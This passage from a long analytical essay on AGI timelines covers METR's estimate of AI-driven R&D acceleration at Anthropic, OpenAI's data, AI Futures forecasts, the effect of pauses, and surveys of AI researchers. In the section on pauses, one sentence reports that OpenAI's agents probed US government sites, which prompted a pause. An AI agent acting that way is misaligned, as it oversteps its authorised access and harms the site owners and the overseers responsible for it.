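The best evidence on how far the loop has progressed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

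METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

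The confidence interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding, and METR could not rule it out.

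The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which makes that explanation much harder to defend. Anthropic finished training three of these internal models, which the public can't test, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

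METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). This is less than a doubling, so the report doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's own finding in September that it had seen no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

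METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three forecasters in the 2023 discussion of remote work, now works at METR. According to thezvi, she believes from the evidence that Anthropic has already passed the point its policy describes as "dramatic acceleration".

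Anthropic's staff describe far larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A gain of that size could be compatible with progress only about twice as fast. In Greenblatt's equation, 12 times the labour with no extra chips makes software progress about 3.9 times as fast. If software had accounted for half of all progress, and growth in training compute for the other half and had continued at the same pace, the overall speed-up would be (3.9 + 1)/2, or about 2.5. METR also considers the self-reports consistent with a doubling of the pace of progress, though hard to interpret.

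Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but a lab also needs research compute, the chips on which it tests ideas. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the lab has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more research compute. He calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In a simple version of the calculation, labour and research compute rise by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting software speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

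It seems fair to credit AI for what has happened so far, since Anthropic arguably had reason to buy those extra chips only because AI made them more useful. The need for chips still matters for the forecast, because a company can copy a model almost for free but not a data centre.

Outsiders cannot settle such questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

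METR took no payment, though it used free computing from Anthropic for its analysis. It disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. The report is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a published experiment, but it is fairly strong testimony because METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

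### What a doubled pace would do to the date of AGI

The measured speed-up is in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader ability in the real world is uncertain. Several of the obstacles on Hassabis's list are not tasks that a program can check, so doubling the growth in scores would not necessarily halve the wait for continual learning. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times as it got more detailed information.

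The imaginary forecasters Anna and Ben, who both named the end of 2035 but with different confidence, illustrate how much the speed-up would matter if it applied to everything that is missing. In this example, both forecasts were based on the old pace, and the new pace holds from the end of 2026.

| Pace compared with the old one | Anna's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
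| Unchanged | 0.5% | 23% |
| 1.3 times | 4% | 31% |
| 2 times | 35% | 46% |
| 3 times | 82% | 60% |

METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. As the value rises across that range, Anna goes from almost ruling out AGI by the end of 2030 to thinking it likely, though far from certain. Ben's forecast changes much less because he had already allowed for the unexpected. Forecasters who had assumed all along that AI would speed up research, probably including Clark, should hardly change their forecasts, since METR's finding is what they predicted.

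### OpenAI's smaller speed-up

Two weeks after METR, OpenAI published richer data that suggest a more modest increase. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, while Epoch estimates that the whole field has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.17 times Epoch's estimate, though the periods and the sets of models differ. Mother Jones notes that this is only a small increase on a measure similar to METR's main one.

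Between March and October, the agents' success rate doubled from 23% on tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the gain may reflect changes in what its researchers choose to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

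People also still came up with most of the important ideas. Pre-training researchers credited humans with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had contributed key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, according to Infobae.

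OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Greenblatt's equation can convert these answers into rough estimates of how much the agents speed up software progress. Losing 30% of research compute would slow progress to 0.7^0.45, or about 85% of its former speed, so agents that exactly offset the loss must speed it up by a factor of about 1.17. The same calculation for losing 40% of the staff gives about 1.32. The question was hypothetical, and the equation may not suit OpenAI, but both figures are well below the 1.7 that METR's work implies for Anthropic, and closer to what the company's own index shows.

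Anthropic may have moved further ahead, its unreleased models may be better at research, or the two companies may be measuring different things. Until someone applies the same method to both, the evidence seems to support a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 1.7, with METR's figure placed at the upper end because it rests on a single laboratory and one year of scores.

Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also gives reason for caution. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. If some of what METR measured had a similar source, it need not continue to build on itself.

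### The forecasts of 2027

METR's report had its greatest effect on the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point a company would rather keep the AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks, so it would meet most of the cognitive definitions of AGI.

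In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's dates for an automated programmer forward by more than a year, to about mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that little had changed since. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. The group reached the new dates in several ways.

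| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on software research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
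| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures for itself. An error in either would shift several rows in the same direction. The full model gives a later date when the group also requires it to match a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026.

The group's own earlier forecasts count against so large a revision. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Suppose that METR's team had a 70% chance of reporting such a figure if it were true, and a 10% chance if it were not. The chance that it is true, given the report, is then

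(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 23%.

For even odds, the chance of a false alarm would have to be below 3%, which is hard to achieve with an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Lifland and colleagues can answer that the 4% came from a faulty model, and they examine several ways it may have gone wrong. They also drew on evidence besides METR's. But if the model was that wrong in August, its February 2027 date deserves little weight now.

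Others who take the evidence seriously have shifted their forecasts less. In a later post, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, the most sceptical of the three forecasters in the 2023 discussion of remote work, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at roughly 20%.

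Erdil's 20% isn't directly comparable, because a superhuman AI researcher could arrive without an intelligence explosion following. Someone who thinks the researcher has a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and that an explosion would then have a 40% chance of following in time, would also put the chance of an explosion at 20%. The disagreement may be mostly about chips, experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, rather than about how good AI will be at research. A 20% chance within about two years is also high for Erdil, who was very sceptical in 2023.

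### What a pause would change

The AI Futures forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in 2026 that assumption became much less certain. On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. Mentat reports that Anthropic had earlier proposed a verifiable way for companies and governments to slow down together, and said it would take part if its rivals verifiably did.

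Actual pauses have been short. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after the company's agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November. Two weeks is about 1% of the time between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and a pause at one company does little to delay AGI if its competitors continue.

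If the pace has doubled and a binding pause then stops all the leading laboratories for a year, Anna's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 35% to 10%, and Ben's from 46% to 35%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies could keep building data centres and thinking about algorithms during the pause, and would restart from a stronger position.

Forecasts for 2027 are more fragile. A median of September 2027 becomes March 2028 after a six-month pause. Even the possibility of one matters. If a forecaster gives a superhuman researcher a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her plain forecast is

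0.55 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3 ≈ 42%.

She can therefore say that the researcher will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no slowdown", and also believe that it probably won't.

Whether the condition of no slowdown holds also depends on the evidence for the forecast, because reports of rapid progress lead people to demand a pause. Lifland and colleagues call for one because of their own forecast dates, and Amodei made his appeal when his laboratory was apparently working twice as fast as before. A slowdown is therefore most likely in the futures where AGI would otherwise come earliest, so readers who treat a conditional date as a plain forecast will make their largest errors with the shortest timelines.

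## What surveys of AI researchers find

The forecasts covered so far come mostly from people who run AI companies or follow them closely. Thousands of others do AI research, many at universities, and surveys of them usually produce later dates. Those dates depend heavily on how the question is worded and who replies.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers four editions, the first from 2016. Each edition asked people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals how soon machines would be able to do various things.

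AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines one milestone, HLMI, as covering every task and another, full automation of labour, as covering every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible rather than what employers adopt, and both exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues without disruption. For full automation of labour, it was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

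The latest edition appeared in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports these details and the new dates for a 50% chance, which are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour.

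| Answers from | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 105 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2016, surveyed researchers gave even odds of HLMI arriving within 45 years. By the end of 2024, that had fallen to 18 years, with most of the change coming after 2022. Part of the change between 2022 and 2023 could reflect a different mix of respondents, because AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023. The five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 is easier to trust because the venues stayed the same.

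Older polls suggest that AI researchers' forecasts for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved in the late 2010s, even as several narrower milestones came to look closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey whose respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the combined date had slipped from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

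### Who replies, and who does not

A survey with a 10% response rate could easily be biased. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that even the 2023 edition's 15% rate was too low to trust, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation. The survey team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits the team could look up, but the team couldn't check whether people who didn't respond held different opinions.

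Nonresponse could skew the average a lot. If the tenth who replied gave HLMI an average chance of 20% by 2030, and the nine tenths who did not reply would have given 10%, the average for the whole group would be 11%. If those who did not reply would have given more than 20%, the survey's average would be too low.

An early poll of 170 respondents, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The conference attendees were the most willing to take part, and they typically predicted earlier dates than the other respondents.

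AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it uses to find participants. People at those companies probably do hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier laboratories.

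But correcting the share of company researchers in the sample would raise the combined forecast only slightly. If they make up 5% of the sample but should make up 15%, and they give a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 while everyone else gives 20%, the correction raises the combined figure from 21.5% to 24.5%. Getting much closer to the lab leaders' forecasts would require arguing that company researchers know more and deserve extra weight, not just that the survey included too few of them.

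### From three numbers to a curve

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts asks some people for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and asks others for the chance by three fixed dates. Adamczewski notes that an analyst must then use judgement both to fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and to combine all the distributions into one.

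Suppose a respondent gives full automation of labour a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 50. She has not said when the chance reaches 50%, so that date depends on the curve the analyst chooses. A straight line through her last two answers reaches 50% after about 73 years, and a curve of the kind used for Anna and Ben reaches it after about 86. Dates like 2098 and 2116 probably depend a good deal on such extrapolation. A figure for 2030 depends on it less, because 2030 is close to the dates respondents gave answers for.

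The usual way to combine the curves is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it isn't necessarily the date a typical respondent would name. If three researchers give HLMI a 60%, 10% and 2% chance by 2030, the average is 24%, even though two of the three put the chance at 10% or less.

AI Impacts found in 2023 that individual researchers disagree a lot. A combined estimate of about 20% could mean that most researchers say about 20%, or that a quarter say 60% and the rest say about 7%.

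### Why every task comes decades before every occupation

The respondents predict that full automation of labour will come 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

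*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the equivalent gap in the 2023 survey to framing. But it describes HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the definition Müller and Bostrom used. Under that definition the gap would hardly need explaining, since most professions are much easier to automate than all of them. AI Impacts instead asks about every task, which makes the two answers inconsistent.

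The inconsistent answers mostly came from different people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 edition, says that respondents received a random subset of the questions. Few of them therefore had to reconcile the two dates. Because the questions were assigned at random, the groups should hold much the same views on average, so the gap must come from the questions rather than the people.

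According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it isn't clear why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and wording may contribute. Plausibly, "every task" is abstract enough that busy respondents may read it as "very capable AI", while "every occupation" brings particular jobs to mind. Respondents may then forecast when AI could do the hardest job they can think of, perhaps surgery or nursery teaching. They may also consider unions, licences and nervous customers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

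If this is right, people answer the question about occupations more literally than the question about tasks (HLMI). The looser reading is arguably closer to what lab leaders mean by AGI, which seldom requires robots or low prices. That is a reason to give the HLMI answers more weight here, as AI Impacts does in its headlines. But this explanation is a guess about what respondents were thinking, and someone who believes that concrete questions produce better forecasts could reasonably prefer the later date from the occupations question.

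The gap between the median dates for the two wordings of the question has narrowed in each edition of the survey since 2022, from about 105 years to 56. It is still about three times as long as the period from December 2024 to the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a more recent project, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public each month about what they expect from AI. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, and it includes superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting competitions.

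The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does not give a total for the AGI question, but 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this wave and the first. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by how people performed in 2025.
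- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page words the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so it is not entirely clear which standard the forecasts refer to.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expect this, assuming it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

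Because the 2050 is conditional, the experts' chance of AGI by that year is only about

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

By the same calculation, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and about 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, which is about 2057, halfway between the curve's 50% and 75% points.

Strictly speaking, one can't multiply medians like this, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Take three panellists:

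| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| David | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Emma | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and their product is 40%. But the median of the last column is only 20%. If David and Emma swapped their answers in the middle column, David's figure in the last column would be 40%, and so would the median. Multiplying the medians works whenever the panellists who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. That pattern seems natural, so 40% is a fair rough figure, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

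The Forecasting Research Institute asks what panellists *will agree on*, which lets it settle the question later without testing an AI system, but opinion can lag behind the facts or run ahead of them. In an earlier wave, the institute confused a forecast of opinion with a forecast of events. It had asked which of several scenarios panellists would later say best matched reality, and first reported the answer for a "rapid" scenario by 2030 as a 23% probability. In a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a reader welcomes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose that scenario. An expert could believe this and still give the scenario almost no chance, if she expects the most optimistic 23% to choose it whatever happens.

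The AGI question reduces this problem by asking about a majority of the panel. Forecasters are still predicting a vote, though, so one who expects the panel to be stubborn will give a later date than the one on which she would declare AGI herself.

### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, published the findings of its panel on the future of AI research. AAAI president Francesca Rossi led a group of 24 experienced researchers who examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The group also ran a survey, which had 475 respondents, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

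zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of the survey's respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 60% thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and facts rather than learned weights.

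Fortune (2025) presented the 76% as support for Yann LeCun's doubts about today's large models. The figure is fair support for the view that scaling alone won't be enough, but it doesn't directly measure when respondents expect AGI, because they could expect the missing ideas to arrive next year or next century. Hassabis, for example, now leans towards thinking that AGI needs one or two major innovations, so he could have answered "unlikely" while forecasting AGI around 2030.

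The question also leaves "current approaches" undefined. In late 2024, one respondent might have taken the phrase to mean ever larger pre-training runs, and counted long chains of reasoning trained by reinforcement learning as new. Another might have counted anything built on a neural network as current. The 76% majority is too large for this ambiguity to reverse, but it is hard to say which later advances would prove the majority wrong.

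### A poll of 103 researchers

The most recent poll gives much earlier dates. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which appear before peer review. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training.

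By that definition, 22.3% (23 people) said that AGI already exists, 24.3% (25) expected it within two years, 19.4% (20) expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% (4) thought it impossible. The median answer falls in the three-to-five-year group, which means around 2029 to 2031.

When asked about methods, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that present methods might be enough, and 19.4% said that they are enough. Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 (68 + 54 − 103) gave both answers. Unless they thought the breakthrough had already happened, these people expect both the breakthrough and AGI within about five years. This is direct evidence that researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon, a point the AAAI result leaves open.

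Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random from all published AI researchers, the 22.3% who think AGI exists would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. The margin on the 52.4% who think a breakthrough is needed is nearly 10 points, so the poll can't establish that a majority holds that view.

The larger worry is that people choose whether to answer an online poll. Suppose that only 10% of researchers believe AGI exists, but that they are 2.6 times as likely as others to fill in a questionnaire about it. They would then make up

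(0.10 × 2.6) / (0.10 × 2.6 + 0.90) ≈ 22%

of the answers. A larger sample gathered in the same way would reproduce this error exactly, with a smaller margin around it.

The poll's respondents may have been unusually worried about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% of respondents said a slower global pace would make them most optimistic, and the same share said a faster one would. The difference may reflect the different questions, or a shift in opinion over the nearly two years between the surveys. But it could also arise if the poll attracted worried people, who tend to expect AGI sooner.

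The poll does show that at least 23 people who have written AI papers think AGI has arrived, so the view is not limited to company executives. It also shows how widely people can differ when they answer the same question in the same week. It cannot show what share of the field holds any of these views to within a few points. Differences between its results and the AI Impacts figures do not establish a trend, because the sample, the definition and the form of the answers all changed.

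### How likely do researchers think AGI is by 2030?

AI Impacts' published summaries of the latest edition give no figure for 2030, so the following numbers are estimates. In the 2023 survey the wait for a 10% chance of HLMI was 4 years and the wait for 50% was 24 years, a factor of 6. The formula used for Anna and Ben turns this factor into a spread, σ = ln(6)/1.28 ≈ 1.40. If the spread stayed the same in December 2024, when the median wait was 18 years and the end of 2030 was 6 years away, the chance of HLMI by then is

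Φ( ln(6/18) / 1.40 ) ≈ 22%.

Other reasonable assumptions give slightly lower estimates. Drawing a straight line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2042 gives 18%, and keeping the bell curve but moving the 10% date to 2028 gives about 17%. So the respondents' combined chance of HLMI by the end of 2030 was probably close to 20%.

The same calculation for full automation of labour, using that forecast's own spread and its median of 2098, gives about 4%. Comparable researchers give odds of one in five when AI Impacts asks about tasks and one in twenty-five when it asks about occupations.

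The institute's panel gave a conditional forecast with quartiles at 2039 and 2050. Fitting a bell curve to those quartiles and multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of only about 2% by the end of 2030. A straight line from zero in 2026 gives about 6%. Both are below AI Impacts' 20%, partly because the panel's figures are medians and AI Impacts' is an average. A median doesn't depend on how high the highest forecasts are, while each answer of 60% raises an average. A panel whose median chance is 5% could easily have an average of 15%.

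| Survey | Who answered | When | Milestone | Result | By the end of 2030 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 people, 72 from an AGI conference | 2012–13 | Most human professions, at a typical level | 50% around 2040–2050 | — |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | AI and machine learning researchers | Late 2019 | Every or almost every task | 50% by 2060 | — |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 1,580 researchers in all, published in six venues | December 2024 | Every task, better and cheaper | 50% by 2042 | 17–22% |
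| AI Impacts, full automation | The same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and cheaper | 50% by 2098 | About 4% |
| AAAI | 475 respondents | Published March 2025 | AGI by scaling current approaches | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | No date asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A standing panel of scientists, economists and others | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, at the 90th percentile | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | 2–6% |
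| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks, at a well-trained person's level | 22.3% say it exists; 43.7% expect it within five years | About 60% of respondents, a share of people and not a probability |
| Metaculus, a crowd forecast | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | Below 50% |

The last row comes from Metaculus, a public site where anyone can enter a forecast, not from a survey of researchers. In late July 2026, its median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stricter question in the table. Its users include some AI researchers but also many people who enjoy forecasting, and they follow the news closely and can revise their answers at any time.

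The forecast dates do not match the difficulty of the milestones. The institute's AGI is in most respects easier than HLMI, because it needs no physical skill and may cost five times as much as a person. It should therefore come first, but the panel's plain median for it is about 2057, while AI Impacts' median for HLMI is 2042. The choice of respondents, the wording and the method of averaging must together shift the dates by more than fifteen years, so a single survey date quoted as "what researchers think" mostly reflects those choices.

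The 20% for HLMI still seems the best starting point for researchers' views on AGI by 2030, because it comes from the largest recent sample with a known list of invitees and a stated response rate. The same curve gave HLMI about a 6% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, but almost nobody thinks machines can yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. Excluding that 6%, as with Legg's old chart, leaves (22 − 6)/(100 − 6), or about 17%.

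The answers are also nearly two years old, and the researchers have since seen a great deal of progress. The median moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. If it had kept moving at that rate until November 2026, it would now be around 2034, and the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 31%.

The institute's panel gives some reason to doubt that opinion moved so fast. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The shift towards bigger effects was modest, but the second survey came before the events of the summer and autumn.

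Researchers who publish at the main AI venues would today probably put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at between 15% and 30%. Their estimate would be nearer the top of that range for a purely cognitive definition, which, unlike high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), doesn't require manual skill or low cost. It would be well below the range if the question led them to consider occupations one by one.

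## The case that present methods will not be enough by 2030

Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up present methods will produce AGI, but this doubt does not rule out AGI by 2030. A sceptic has to show both that present methods lack something important and that nobody is likely to develop it within about four years.

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy have made the best-known arguments for doubting that present methods will be enough by 2030. Hassabis also lists most of the gaps they describe, so they disagree with him mainly about how hard those gaps will be to close.

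### LeCun and the limits of text

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own start-up, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at the RAISE conference in July 2026 he called large language models a dead end and said he had left Meta to build world models. A world model takes the present state of a scene and a possible action, and predicts what happens next. A system can use one to try out many sequences of actions before it acts. LeCun's designs predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore details that don't matter for planning, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

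He thinks text is a poor source for this kind of knowledge. People write for readers who already know that a cup falls when it slides off a table. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives the figures he uses. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which at three bytes each is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second her eyes have sent her brain about 100 terabytes.

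These totals are about the same size, so they show that the child gets different data, but not vastly more. Most of her visual data is also repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and people blind from birth develop general intelligence without it. The argument is stronger as a claim about acting, because a child can push a cup and see what happens, while a model trained on text only gets descriptions of what happened when others did so. But that is a reason to train on video and interaction as well as text, which developers can do with neural networks much like today's, and only a weak reason to think they need an entirely different design.

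LeCun has not softened his view of language models. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an October interview in which he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Dario Amodei "deluded". None of these statements gives a date for AGI. If AMI Labs succeeded in 2028, LeCun would be right about language models and AGI might still arrive by 2030.

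### Marcus's ten tasks

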